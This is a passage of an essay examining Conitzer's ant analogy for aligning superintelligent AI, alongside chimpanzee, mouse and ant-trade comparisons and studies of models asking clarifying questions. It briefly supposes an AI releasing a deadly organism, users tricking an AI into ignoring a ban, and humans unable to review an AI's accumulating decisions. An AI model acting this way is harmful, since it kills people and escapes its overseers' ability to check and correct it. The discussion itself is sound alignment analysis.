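Fred's volition is easy to find because he only has to learn one fact, and his wish for a diamond stays the same. To understand relativity, an ant would need something like language and arithmetic, an idea of the distant future, and probably curiosity, and any of these could give it new wants. One improved ant might long to see other colonies grow, while another that understood the same physics might be more attached to its nest and find the journey horrifying. Nothing about the original ant seems to determine which of these it would become.

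Conitzer therefore doubts that the question has a meaning, since an ant that could comprehend such possibilities would have to be different. Yudkowsky recognised a version of this difficulty for people. He also imagined Fred as a hunter-gatherer who had never heard of AI, and asked what code Fred would want a friendly AI to run. Fred would need years of education to answer, and his answer would depend on the person he became. Yudkowsky accepted that humanity as a whole might likewise not want anything coherent, in which case he wanted the AI to stop rather than force an answer.

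Moret is more hopeful. He argues that an AI could build a detailed model of a squirrel's mind and improve the model's knowledge and reasoning without touching the squirrel. People cannot work out their own idealised preferences either, he says, so a squirrel's lack of abstract thought is no reason to leave it out. He admits that nobody has any idea what a squirrel's idealised preferences would be. Moret makes a good case that one could run the procedure on an ant, but he does not show that different ways of improving the model of the ant would lead to the same wishes. If they don't, the Council has no reason to act on one result over another.

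Infants fall between ants and adult humans. Yudkowsky observes that a six-month-old baby has no wish to become an adult; its genes lead it to grow up, and its parents want it to. An AI that extrapolated the baby's wishes too literally might turn it into a "super-infant", with great intelligence and the wants of a baby. He thinks this would probably be a terrible mistake, though he leaves room for future people to disagree. But a baby normally grows into someone who can learn physics, which gives an AI a natural path for extending the baby's wishes. An ant has no such path, while people have at least part of one, because they have often learned things their ancestors could not have imagined and been glad of it. It is unclear how far that path continues towards a superintelligence's understanding.

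The question about the fungus surely has an answer, even though the question about physics may not. Yudkowsky's hunter-gatherer would not want an AI to turn the solar system into paperclips, even though he doesn't know what either of them is. Similarly, if an ant can be said to want anything, it does not want its colony to die, and it doesn't need a theory of infection to want this. Almost any way of improving the ant would leave that wish intact.

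Yudkowsky also proposed that an AI should trust distant versions of people more when they say "stop" than when they ask for something. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that people's far more advanced selves would place a huge value on cheesecake. That is a fair reason to prevent anyone from destroying cheesecake, but a poor reason to fill people's lives with it now. Under this rule, a Council that was 80 per cent sure about space travel would keep it possible but not launch anything. He guessed that people would want the AI to provide something like emergency first aid and leave them to run their own lives. A Council that took his advice would treat the fungus and do very little else. He was already revising some of these rules when he published them.

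*Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) relies on extrapolation even less. It proposes that AI should first meet a minimum standard of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules, because these are useful for almost any goal. It compares them to the philosopher John Rawls's "primary goods", things people have reason to want whatever else they want. For ants, health would be an obvious example, and the humans could protect it without settling any questions about spaceships. But the standard would forbid the false message about food beyond the resin, even if every idealised ant approved of it. An AI guided only by extrapolated wishes would send the message in that case, and some people would no doubt prefer that AI during an epidemic.

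### If there are moral facts

The Council might tire of guessing and maximise the ants' pleasure minus their pain. Conitzer objects that this would reflect the Council's view of what is good for ants more than what the ants want. The objection is weaker if the Council's view is correct, and whether it could be correct depends on moral realism, the position that some things are right or wrong as a matter of fact.

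If moral realism is true, an asker could just tell the AI to "do what is right." The asker wouldn't need to know what that was, because a superintelligence would be more likely than people to work it out. Conitzer notes that the AI would also have to be inclined to do what is right, either by nature or because people had trained it well enough. People might also hate the result. He imagines that the right thing turns out to be letting humanity gradually die out and filling the universe with a society of lizards. If there are no moral facts, the AI can't fall back on them when its instructions are faulty, so he expects unintended harm to be harder to avoid.

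Yudkowsky thought that idealised preferences would lead an AI to the moral facts if there were an argument so compelling that any open-minded person had to accept it, since people's improved selves would accept it too. He did not expect to find one. Moret points out that moral realism could be true even if idealised preferences didn't arrive at the truth. These views are compatible, because the procedure would find only the moral facts that people would be persuaded by once they thought clearly enough, which probably excludes the one about the lizards.

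Moral realism seems to matter less for requests than this contrast suggests. The requests for the diamond and the antifungal depend only on facts about what Fred and the ants want, and those facts exist whether or not moral realism is true. People who ask an AI to do what is right are also poorly placed to check its answer. If it announced that the moral truth was lizards, they could not tell whether it had made a discovery or a mistake.

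Conitzer also suggests that aligning a superintelligence may be "philosophy-complete". The term comes from the theory of computation, where a problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and solving it would also solve every other problem in the class. Here it means that aligning a superintelligence really well would require resolving every problem in philosophy, or at least every well-posed one. Besides moral realism, his main example is whether an outsider can know what someone else's experience is like. A superintelligence might know everything about physics and the brain and still lack this knowledge, like the scientist in Frank Jackson's thought experiment who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and knows all about colour but has never seen red.

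He calls the suggestion bold, and two main examples are not much support for a claim about all of philosophy. Only some of his own memoirs fit it. The humans with fixed tasks, the private scholars, the advisers and the humans limited to recognisable actions all fail because they don't use an antifungal, and nobody needs a theory of consciousness to see that they should have. Hard philosophical questions arise only with the sacred hill and the Council, where the ants are already protected from disease and the question is what more to do for them. So the claim is more plausible for the best possible alignment than for alignment that prevents catastrophe.

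The comparison with computing also offers some encouragement. Nobody has a fast method that always finds the shortest route through a large number of towns, but delivery companies manage well with routes that are nearly the shortest. Conitzer similarly suggests that people might find reasonably good answers with the help of AI that is advanced but not yet superhuman, or by reflecting for a long time before anyone builds a superintelligence.

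### How much seven stories can show

Conitzer says his list may have left out something important, and he calls this a genuine shortcoming. He would be very interested in an approach that avoids all the problems he describes.

The stories also rely heavily on one disease, a fungus that ants cannot understand, which defeats four of the seven arrangements. If the threat had been a flood, the advisers could perhaps have told the ants to move to higher ground, and the humans limited to recognisable actions could have carried them there. The memoirs therefore show that each of these arrangements excludes some valuable help. They don't show how often the ants would need that help, which we would want to know before choosing between, for example, an AI that only gives advice and one that acts.

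One half of the dilemma holds regardless of the stories, because a rule that limits the helper to methods the asker can understand will exclude any better method that the asker cannot. The other half is the claim that once the helper may use such methods, the asker can no longer direct or check it. Conitzer supports this claim with three examples, the farms, the sacred hill and the Council, but other cases might turn out better.

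*taming the alignment problem*, a post on the Alignment Forum, lists five kinds of target for alignment. One is "corrigible" AI, which lets people correct it or switch it off. None of the memoirs is about a helper of this kind. Suppose the ants could release a scent that made every human stop. They would have little reason to use it against the farms, because they see only an anteater that appears from nowhere and humans who rush to kill it. They might well use it against the antifungal, which they notice as a strange smell on human hands. The scent would then stop the treatment but not the farms, so the lack of a corrigible helper, at least, does not weaken his case.

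A limit on results weakens it more. Suppose the ants' instructions amount to letting no colony lose more ants in a season than it used to, leaving the hills as they are, and doing no more than this requires. The humans could use the antifungal but could not run the farms, which kill ants, and they would have no reason to settle Mars. The ants could even check some of the results, since they can notice dead nestmates.

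A very literal helper could still keep deaths down by stopping the queens from laying eggs. But Conitzer has mostly set over-literal obedience aside, so he cannot rely much on such loopholes. Harm that builds up slowly is a more serious worry, because the ants might not notice it until too late. He could also repeat his complaint about the sacred hill, that the ants would miss whatever the universe offers beyond it.

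The chapter appears to have received no full-length published reply. It is now in *Contemporary Debates in the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, edited by Nyholm, Kasirzadeh and Zerilli (2026), part of a series that usually pairs opposing essays. Conitzer's has no partner, although it appears under the heading "Can We Solve the Value Alignment Problem?" Going by the editors' summaries, two later chapters are relevant. In one, Roman Yampolskiy argues that people could safely control an AI only if it did not exceed human abilities. That is more pessimistic than the memoirs, in which humans far exceed the ants and still follow their instructions, though only because Conitzer assumes that they do.

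According to Nyholm and colleagues' summary of her chapter, Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes between a perfectionist standard for alignment and a standard of adequacy. Conitzer applies something close to the perfectionist standard when he finds no completely satisfactory answer. The sacred hill might meet a standard of adequacy, and the limit on results probably would if someone kept watching for slow harm. Conitzer partly concedes this, writing that some of his scenarios may not be that bad and that people might settle for one of them, as long as they acknowledge what they would be giving up.

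## A chimpanzee asks for more bananas

Conitzer's ants never learn what their helpers are doing, and most of his argument depends on this. A chimpanzee can learn a lot about the people who feed it, so it is a better test of how wide the capability gap must be before whoever is asking for help is in the ants' position.

Chimpanzees often beg by holding a hand towards another animal's mouth so that it might drop or spit out some food, according to *The origin of great ape gestural forms*. A person holding a banana would easily understand the gesture and could hand over the fruit, but the chimpanzee would be hungry again by evening. An orchard would feed it for years, but it can only ask for food that is already there. If the person spent the day planting banana shoots instead, the chimpanzee would think they had ignored it. In *A parable about artificial intelligence*, chimpanzees put a man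 to work because he peels bananas so well, and he is the one who thinks of farming bananas.

### What a chimpanzee can ask for

*Bonobo and chimpanzee gestures overlap extensively in meaning* sorts 2,321 successful gestures by bonobos, close relatives of chimpanzees, into just 14 kinds, according to the response that seemed to satisfy the gesturing animal. Twelve of these responses start or develop an activity, such as grooming or travelling together, and two stop something. Chimpanzee gestures have much the same meanings. For example, *Primate origins of discourse-managing gestures* reports 39 uses of a gesture in which a wild chimpanzee flings a hand at another animal. It meant "move away" in 73 per cent of cases and "stop that" in the rest.

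A chimpanzee can therefore ask for food, and it can ask for safety or an end to pain if the danger or pain comes from another animal that might listen. But it uses each gesture to ask somebody nearby to do something now. These are in effect method requests, and the wants behind them are much broader.

People have helped wild apes with these wants in ways that no ape could have suggested. The chimpanzees of Gombe, in Tanzania, live in a national park, where the law limits what people may do to the forest. A chimpanzee that flings out a hand might drive off one man with an axe, but the law also deters people who have never been there. *Consequences of Non-Intervention for Infectious Disease in African Great Apes* recounts that people vaccinated the Gombe chimpanzees during an apparent polio outbreak, and gorillas in the Virunga mountains during a measles outbreak. A few gorillas also received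 a tetanus vaccine while vets had them immobilised with drugs to treat snare wounds. An ape with a wire round its wrist wants the wire off, but it would be unlikely to ask for the drugs.

Vaccination is probably the help a chimpanzee is least able to request, because a healthy chimpanzee feels nothing wrong. The same paper favors hiding vaccines in bait as a long-term approach. A chimpanzee that begged for a banana might then get one with a vaccine inside, and would judge it by the taste.

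Even a plain request for bananas can have effects that the chimpanzee cannot assess. Researchers at Gombe gave out bananas at a feeding station from 1963 to 2000, according to *Personality in the chimpanzees of Gombe National Park*. Some scientists thought that feeding made wild chimpanzees more aggressive and blamed it for reports of lethal fighting between groups. *Toshisada Nishida (1941–2011)* rejects this explanation. At Mahale, also in Tanzania, feeding ended in 1982 and the chimpanzees' aggression towards their neighbours hardly changed. Researchers also saw violence at sites where they had never fed the animals. This is fairly good evidence that feeding did not cause the fighting between groups, though it could still have done smaller kinds of harm. People needed records from several sites to learn even this much, and a chimpanzee asking for bananas would not have thought to raise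 the question.

### Mice with a research agenda

*Concrete Problems in Human Safety* is a parody in which mice write a research paper about the danger from humans. Its title plays on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a well-known paper from 2016. The supposed authors are Matthias Little, of the "Mouseachusetts Institute of Technology", and Algie King, whose names seem to come from mice in fiction. The real author is uncertain, but may be the researcher Milan Cvitkovic, since one copy comes from his website. The joke date of 200,021 BC suggests that the parody was written in 2021.

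Little and King's *Concrete Problems in Human Safety* proposes three projects for mice. The first is to study "sense risks", which might arise because humans smell and hear differently from mice. The second is to make sure that human hunting and gathering "remains motivated by a desire to provide surplus food to mice". The third is to find reliable ways to stay in control of humans, since earlier safeguards, such as spreading plague, have weaknesses.

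The mice judge humans by food, warm nesting sites and the number of predators. Humans have done very well by these measures, as easily accessible food has more than quadrupled in 12,000 years. Mice can check these things themselves, so the measures are sensible for outcome requests. But mice that consider only these measures would never ask for a cure for a mouse disease or a law against experiments on mice.

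The mice also misunderstand why they get what they want. Humans store grain for themselves, but they store it badly enough that mice can get at it. The mice mistake this side effect for the humans' purpose, so they plan to preserve a motive that never existed. The Gombe chimpanzees could have made the same mistake, since the people with the bananas were recording their behaviour every day and presumably wanted them nearby for that reason. Anyone who doesn't know why they are being helped can't predict what would make the help stop. The mice have begun to suspect this. They cite their own version of the orthogonality thesis, the claim in AI safety that a mind can combine any level of intelligence with almost any goal, and conclude that a human might even want to keep mice away from its food.

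### Could people understand anything an AI understands?

The astrophysicist Martin Rees has suggested that some aspects of reality may be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's, and that people may not know it. The physicist David Deutsch, who founded the field of quantum computation, replies that people can understand anything that anyone can explain. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes this argument from his book *The Beginning of Infinity*.

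Part of Deutsch's argument comes from the theory of computation, in which a computer is universal if its basic operations can carry out any computation, given enough time and memory. *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (Deutsch, 2019) holds that all thinking is computation and that human brains are universal. A person could therefore think anything an AI could, limited only by speed and memory, and technology can add both, as pencil and paper already do on a small scale. Deutsch thinks that believing only superhuman minds can understand some part of the world is no better than believing in the supernatural.

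The result about computers is solid, but being able to carry out a computation is different from understanding it. One commenter on the quoted passage says they could probably compute a certain gigantic number, given an endless notebook, endless time and "lots of drugs", and still have no idea what to make of it. Another says they could have learned the rules for manipulating logical symbols in kindergarten without seeing their point. A defender of Deutsch replies that Deutsch never treated the two abilities as the same. That seems a fair reading, but then universal computation cannot prove Deutsch's claim about explanation, which depends instead on his view that the ability to explain arrived in humans in a single jump and has no higher level.

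Relying on extra memory and speed is also a problem if people have to keep the brains they have. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *David Deutsch*, Deutsch raises the ant comparison himself and says that part of the difference is only hardware, which people can fix by adding more. Patel doubts that anyone could expand a brain so easily, and Conitzer's ground rules forbid it. Deutsch also guesses that intricate changes to an ape's neurons could give it a fully human intellect, though he thinks making them would be highly immoral. If he is right, even a chimpanzee could come to understand an orchard if its brain were rebuilt, so the relevant limit for someone making a request is what they can learn with the brain they have.

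Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, argues that humans differ from chimpanzees in having symbolic language and technology that improves from one generation to the next. Each was a step from nothing to something, which can be taken only once. An AI might have better physics than people do, but it could not repeat the move from no physics to some. This argument doesn't depend on extra hardware. Vinding quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who says goldfish fail to understand people mainly because they cannot think abstractly at all. He also quotes the writer Ramez Naam, who notes that people can already work out limits on a computer built around a star, such as how long its signals would take to reach another one.

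This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a superintelligence would be a complete mystery, but general knowledge is not always enough to check a request. For example, someone could know how fast a star-sized computer can send messages without knowing whether its plan for the world's farms is good.

Vinding also questions how much room there is above people, using chess as an example. The Elo system rates an early beginner at around 300. The best human rating ever is 2882, and estimates put a perfect player at about 3600, so most of the range from beginner to perfection lies within human ability. A player rated *d* points below an opponent can expect to score, on average,

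$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{d/400}}$$

points per game, counting a draw as half. For the best human against a perfect player, *d* is 718 and *E* is about 0.016, or fewer than two points in a hundred games. The remaining gap is small on the scale and still enough to lose almost every time. Chess players can at least see who won, which is more than the chimpanzee can do with its vaccine. Vinding admits that one game cannot represent every ability.

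### Culture as the human advantage

The evolutionary biologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* that people got so far ahead more because human groups could learn from one another over generations than because of innate intelligence. Chimpanzees and orangutans do almost as well as human toddlers in tests of spatial reasoning, tool use, causality and quantity, the Canadian research organisation CIFAR reports, while humans excel most at social learning. One such comparison, which Darwinian Business' *Collective Brains* (2016) summarises, tested 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 two-year-old children. The results help show where each species starts, but the toddlers will go on to learn far more than the apes.

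Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023), in *What Makes Us Smart?*, point out that schoolchildren now solve problems that would have seemed impossible to the smartest people in earlier societies, because other people have given them numbers, fractions and algebra. They also describe an experiment in which volunteers learned from the previous "generation" of volunteers how to tie climbing knots or edit photographs. Some groups had access to more teachers than others. By the last generation, the worst performer in the groups with more teachers did better than the best performer in the groups with fewer.

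Henrich warns against explaining the difference between people and chimpanzees with "magic bullets" such as language. He treats language, tools and cooperation as products of a long process in which culture and genes evolved together. If that process accounts for most of the difference, people already have what the chimpanzee lacks, and the chimpanzee's failure to understand orchards is weak evidence that people would fail to understand an AI.

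However, culture also lets people rely on methods they don't understand. In Patel's interview *Joseph Henrich — Humans defeated smarter species with cultural evolution*, Henrich describes the long procedure South Americans developed to remove cyanide from bitter cassava. Rinsing the cassava a little improves the taste but leaves enough poison to build up over time. When the plant reached Africa without the full procedure, people ate it and fell ill. When people are asked why they follow such customs, they typically answer that it is their custom. They are much like someone following a superintelligence's advice, except that their customs have been tested for centuries.

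Patel suggests to Henrich that AI could open a new gap by the same route. AI systems could copy everything they know, exchange it without words and run in enormous numbers. People might then be like the Tasmanians, whom the sea cut off from everyone else's inventions. Henrich finds the idea interesting but has no strong opinion. He worries that such systems would lose the copying mistakes, chance meetings and outside shocks that have produced so many human innovations. If Patel is right, people could fall very far behind just because the AI systems' culture moved faster, even if Vinding's first step can't be repeated.

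People can sometimes catch up. Michael Muthukrishna, Henrich's co-author, gives the example of AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players in 2016 and 2017 with strategies that people had missed in centuries of play. Players studied the new strategies and measurably improved, according to Baillie Gifford's *AI isn't coming for your job, it's coming for your mind* (2026). Go is an easy case, though, because its rules are short and every game has a result.

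### Could a gap open anyway?

Conitzer doubts that people are already near the top of what intelligence can reach, because humans appeared so recently. Human skulls probably stopped growing about 200,000 years ago, according to Henrich and Muthukrishna, and the leading explanation is that bigger heads made birth too dangerous. AI hardware doesn't have that limit on its size. This makes much more capable minds look possible, but it doesn't show that people would be unable to follow their explanations.

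For that further step, Conitzer relies partly on people's trouble with quantum physics, which Rees used as an example of something people do understand. They probably mean different kinds of understanding, since physicists can use the theory without finding it intuitive. The example would support this step better if some important decisions required an intuitive grasp of the theory.

Time may be a more serious limit than comprehension. Deutsch accepts that some problems would take a person longer than the age of the universe, and practical deadlines are usually much shorter. Suppose a fungus will ruin the world's wheat within a year, and an AI has a cure that would take people five years to understand. They have to accept or refuse it without understanding it, as the ants would. But by the sixth year they can find out whether the AI told them the truth and make their next request accordingly,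 which the ants can never do.

The advantage disappears if the helper keeps getting further ahead. Suppose an AI takes 1,000 important steps a day, and a person needs an hour to understand each one. Fifty people working eight hours a day can get through 400. After a year, 219,000 steps are unreviewed, and the people are reading about decisions made months earlier. A commenter on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* imagines waking for one day a month while everyone else carries on, and expects to be completely overwhelmed after a few such days. This could happen even if the commenter were able to understand each thing they had missed.

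### Smaller gaps than the ants'

Conitzer suspects that many alignment researchers have in mind a less extreme gap between AI and people than the one between people and ants. He describes five possibilities. His descriptions suggest some answers about how people should word their requests in each case, though he doesn't discuss this himself.

| The AI is | Method requests | Outcome requests |
|---|---|---|
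| Somewhat smarter than people at everything | Usable, though often wasteful | Usable |
| Far superior in some abilities only | Usable | Usable if people can test the result before anyone acts on it |
| A very good imitator of people | Usable | Usable for familiar work |
| Able to build a much stronger AI | Usable, including a ban on building one | Usable for other work |
| Vastly smarter, but ignorant of what it is like to be human | Usable, but they exclude its best methods | Usable if people can keep describing their experience to it |

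The first AI understands every subject about as well as a very talented person could understand one after a lifetime of study. People could still usefully take part in decisions if they divided the subjects among specialists. Conitzer doesn't find this future very plausible and gives more credence to an AI that is vastly superior in only some respects. Such an AI might design and release an organism that kills everyone, even if it could not keep itself running for a year afterwards. "Design an enzyme that breaks down this plastic" is a reasonable outcome request for this AI, because a laboratory can test the enzyme. "Get rid of plastic waste" would let it act on a large scale in a world it only partly understands.

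An AI that imitates people would mostly choose from options people already know, so fewer of its options would surprise us. But its understanding might be shallow, and it could make an odd mistake when a task was unfamiliar. Conitzer also thinks its mere presence could gradually damage something essential in society. Wording requests better would not prevent that, because millions of requests could each succeed and still do the damage together.

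An AI need not be superintelligent to build a stronger one. People could forbid it to build a successor, but they would still have to worry about accidents and about users who trick it into ignoring the ban. Asking it for a safe successor is much riskier. Conitzer expects that the AI would know almost as little as people do about how things look to a superintelligence, so neither the AI nor the people asking could check the result.

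The last AI may understand perfectly how pain works in the nervous system but not know what it is like to be in pain. The person then knows something the AI doesn't, and a request for an outcome, such as "make my back stop hurting", can work as long as the person keeps telling the AI how their back feels. Conitzer allows that people might also be able to give the AI enough of this information in advance. He finds the ant analogy especially strained here, because the humans in it have experiences of their own. Similarly, a vet treating a chimpanzee's injured hand knows what a sore hand is like, so she can guess why the chimpanzee won't put weight on it.

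## Ants that could talk

A vet has to guess why a chimpanzee won't use its hand, because the chimpanzee can't tell her, whereas a person with a bad back can tell an AI what's wrong. Katja Grace (2023), who researches the future of AI, argues in *We Don't Trade with Ants* that this difference undermines the most common form of the ant analogy.

When someone suggests that advanced AI might trade with people instead of killing them, someone else replies that people don't trade with ants. This reply rests on the assumptions that ants have nothing worth buying and that people could take it if they did. Grace thinks this is broadly wrong, even about ants. Trade includes swapping things that already exist, but it also creates value when one party can do something the other needs.

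Ants could do a lot that people need. They could clean the insides of pipes and the outsides of tall buildings, carry glue to a crack in a pipe while the water is off, look for smoke inside walls, or dig a tunnel for a new pipe so that nobody has to dig up the garden. They could chase other insects off crops, and farmers have used ants for pest control since about 400 AD. They could also leave the kitchen, which would save someone the trouble of killing them. People can't get much of this by force, because killing the ants would save the crumbs but wouldn't get the work done.

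Grace then estimates a daily wage for a colony of a million ants. Each ant eats about 2 milligrams a day, so the colony needs 2 kilograms of food, which costs around $3 if the ants accept sugar. She raises this to $5 to tempt them away from foraging. For that, they might sweep a small cafeteria, where she guesses the floor collects about 50 grams of crumbs. Meat ants take weeks to strip an animal carcass, and if they need three weeks for a 1.5-kilogram bandicoot, they move about 70 grams a day. Light cleaning by a person costs about $35 an hour in the United States, so $5 would buy less than nine minutes.

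The figures are rough and aren't quite consistent, since a million ants that ate 2 kilograms a day and brought home 70 grams would starve. Presumably the colony on the bandicoot was much smaller than a million, or was also feeding elsewhere. Either correction helps her case, because the ants would then need less food or do more work.

She concludes that people don't hire ants because they can't explain the job or the payment to them. She allows that ants may also lack the necessary concepts, or be unable to remember a promise they made five minutes ago. But even a simple message, such as that leaving the house at once would earn them a plate of honey in the garden, would benefit both sides if ants could understand it. An AI can talk to people, so the main reason people don't trade with ants would not stop an AI from trading with people.

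### Would people pay a talking ant?

Many readers who replied to the essay doubted that language was the main thing missing. People can communicate with dogs, and dogs understand rewards, but one reader pointed out that Lassie gets a biscuit however many millions her trainer earns. People who wanted more obliging wolves bred dogs rather than negotiating with wolves. Another reader said they would gladly pay their dog to stop eating deer droppings, which can lead to expensive vet visits, but couldn't explain the deal to it.

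Both readers could be right. Better communication would probably add some trades, but the stronger party might still find it easier to change the weaker one than to trade with it. Humans might breed more useful ants, for example, which Grace does not discuss. An AI that could alter people would have a similar alternative to trading with them.

Slavery is a harder case for her argument. In a reply to the essay, which AI Impacts published, Lorenzo Buonanno remarks that slave owners did not trade with slaves, even though slaves could talk as well as their owners. Another participant answers that an exploitative exchange is still a trade. Whether it counts as one is mostly a matter of definition, and people who hope to trade with a superintelligence do not have this kind of exchange in mind.

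The example also weakens her claim that people can't take the ants' labour by force. People can't do this now partly because they have no way to threaten an ant. A shared language would allow threats as well as offers, and one of her examples of a useful message, "go over there and we won't kill you", is a threat. One reader imagined the ants replying that poison would cost the householder $20 and that they would leave for $1. Another reader thought most householders would call this extortion, since the ants had no right to be in the house.

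A weak party does better when it holds something the strong party can't easily take back. Monkeys in Bali steal tourists' belongings and return them in exchange for snacks, according to a reply to the AI Impacts essay. The tourists make the trade because they can't catch the monkeys.

The ants also have to be worth their keep. Let *s* be the daily cost of supporting the colony, *v* the value of its work to the employer, and *c* the cost of the cheapest other way to get the same work done. A wage *w* that both sides would accept, and that the ants could live on, has to satisfy

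$$s \le w \le \min(v, c)$$

If *s* is $3 and the alternative is a human cleaner, the ants could probably earn a wage of $5. If someone then invents a robot that sweeps the cafeteria for $1 a day, nobody will pay the ants more than $1, which buys enough sugar for about a third of them. The rest will have to go back to foraging, if they still have somewhere to forage. According to one of the most detailed replies to the essay, people would fail this test with a superintelligence, because some machine would always do a person's job with fewer resources.

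The usual answer from economics is comparative advantage. If the robot could earn more by washing skyscrapers, its owner should leave the floor to the ants, even though the robot sweeps better. But this works only while robots are scarce. If another robot costs less than the ants do, the owner can use one for the floor and one for the skyscrapers. *On comparative advantage and AGI* adds that the principle determines who should do which job to produce the most in total but does not guarantee anyone a living wage, and gives the example of horses, which are fewer now than they used to be.

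Grace anticipates part of this objection. She accepts that AI may eventually do everything people can do. But that could happen some time after AI becomes very powerful, and people might keep a range of niche jobs in the meantime. Even a creature with no skills can be useful to a stronger one by moving out of its way.

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, is less hopeful in his reply to the AI Impacts essay. He thinks human bodies are the best equipment for very few goals, so an AI that kept people only for their work would inevitably phase them out. He concludes that nobody should build an AI that has no concern for human welfare. Grace could agree, since she says it bothers her that people get the details of the ant analogy wrong, even if their conclusion is correct. She seems to be right about the ants, but people's ability to talk would not by itself give a superintelligence a reason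 to pay them.

AI models don't currently get paid either. Max H points out in *Max H's Shortform* that people pay OpenAI for access to ChatGPT but can't pay the model itself, at least not in a way that it would understand and enforce. Max H therefore thinks today's AI systems are more like the ants. People still get a great deal of help from these systems by talking to them, so a shared language is useful for more than offering payment.

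### Explaining, answering and complaining

Suppose an ant colony under a lawn can talk to the gardener, who wants to help. The nest keeps flooding. The only fix the ants know is to build up the rim of the entrance, so they ask for sand. The gardener brings some, but the nest floods again.

This time the ants explain that they wanted the sand because water was getting in. The gardener asks whether this happens only when it rains, and they say it happens every evening, even after a dry day. She realises the water is coming from her lawn sprinkler and turns it off. A week later the ants complain that the soil has become too dry for their young, so she turns the sprinkler back on and points it away from the nest. The ants could also offer to stay out of her kitchen. That might get them help sooner, though a gardener like this one would probably have helped anyway.

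The ants still don't know what a sprinkler is. They talked only about water, evenings and dry soil, and the gardener supplied the knowledge they lacked. Once they gave their reason, they were asking for an outcome rather than a method, so she could look for a remedy they would never have thought of. Their first request for an outcome set no limit on dryness, because it didn't occur to them that a nest could get too dry. They didn't need to foresee this, since they could complain when it happened.

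The spider had to fit everything into one message, so it had good reason to choose its words carefully. In a conversation, the first wording matters less, provided that the asker notices a mistake while it can still be undone. If the gardener had dug up the nest to lay a drain, the ants' complaints would have come too late.

### Words without the concepts

The gardener could teach the ants the word "sprinkler", and they might use it correctly whenever the lawn was wet in the evening. But they would share little of her concept of a sprinkler, because they wouldn't know that it was attached to a pipe or that she could move it.

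Some replies to the essay make a similar point about work. A colony might understand "clean this floor and we'll give you sugar" but be unable to tell when the floor was clean enough, or where to put the crumbs after someone had moved the bin. Ants that agreed to leave a house might return in a week because they can't think about the future. On this view, ants are of little use to people mainly because they can't think flexibly enough, and language would not change that.

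Grace doubts that people would need anything close to an AI's full range of concepts to trade productively with it, even if they could not conceive of most of them. That seems right for simple bargains, and the flooded nest suggests that it is also right for many requests. The ants could describe the problem and recognise when it was gone, even though they could not describe the best remedy.

Language helps less when the asker can't grasp what is at stake. Suppose builders will dig up the lawn in spring, and the colony's best option is to move now to a shadier spot behind the shed. The gardener can tell the ants that their nest will be destroyed, and they know what a destroyed nest is. But if they can't think further ahead than tomorrow, they will see no danger and stay. She can then move them against their will or let the builders dig up the nest, and teaching them more words won't make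 the choice easier. A helper with an antifungal faces much the same choice if the ants can't understand disease.

The gardener may be able to describe the choice in terms the ants understand. If they can count their dead, she can tell them that most of them will die if they stay and very few if they move. People often make medical decisions this way, using survival rates for treatments they don't understand. But any such summary leaves things out. The move might save the workers but leave the colony too far from other nests for its young queens to find mates. An honest gardener would mention this, but the ants couldn't tell if she left it out.

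The ants could test her on smaller matters first. If she correctly tells them every morning for a month whether water will come that evening, they have some reason to believe her about the builders. Her record is weaker evidence if she has something to gain by misleading them about the nest. A reader of the essay noted that people already send ants one kind of message they understand, poison bait that tastes like food.

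People have far more in common with language models than the ants have with the gardener. A person who lacks a concept can usually ask for an explanation and learn from it, which the ants can't do. But the person still has to know that something is missing. The model can help them notice by asking questions, as the gardener did, instead of guessing.

### What language models do with incomplete requests

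Models do not always ask for clarification, even when they can tell that a request is unclear. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested ten models on 1,000 questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for example, has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most of the models identified a majority of the ambiguous ones, often 60 to 80 per cent. When given only the question, they almost always answered it. Even the models that asked for clarification most often did so for only about 5 per cent of the ambiguous questions. Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages made them ask even less.

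The gap is probably somewhat smaller than it looks, because many of the models also called clear questions ambiguous, so some of their correct judgements came from a tendency to call any question ambiguous. The models were also fairly old, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Su and Cardie suggest that training is the cause, since a model learns to answer if human raters prefer getting an answer to being asked a question.

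A wrong guess about Annie does little harm, but an agent that guesses wrongly at the start of a long task can waste all the work that follows. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) created 285 incomplete tasks by taking tasks that agents could already do and deleting one or two pieces of information from the instructions, such as which file to use or what counts as a "top" customer. Agents attempted each task three times without being able to ask questions and three times with a tool that let them question a simulated user. This user was another language model that knew the missing details and answered only questions about them.

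The table gives results for four of the five models on 100 tasks that required an agent to choose and operate various software tools. A task counts as a success if at least one of the three attempts passed.

| Model | Attempts in which it asked | Success with full instructions | Success with details missing | Success when it could ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 100% | 47% | 78% |
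| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 100% | 42% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 87% | 39% | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 93% | 44% | 65% |

Asking recovered more than half of the performance that models lost when instructions were incomplete, except for Gemini 3 Flash, which asked least often. The loss is weaker evidence about ordinary use because of how Pu and colleagues selected the tasks. They kept only tasks that Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and one other model had managed with full instructions, and they picked half of the incomplete versions because agents had failed them every time. The gain from asking is better evidence, since it comes from comparing the same incomplete tasks with and without the chance to ask.

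The models could sometimes do without the missing information. On a set of software repair tasks, Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 79 per cent of the time whether or not it could ask questions, and when it could, it asked in only 11 per cent of attempts. An agent repairing software can look through the existing code, which often shows what the user must have meant. GPT-5.2 asked in 81 per cent of attempts on the same tasks, and being able to ask raised its success rate from 69 to 91 per cent.

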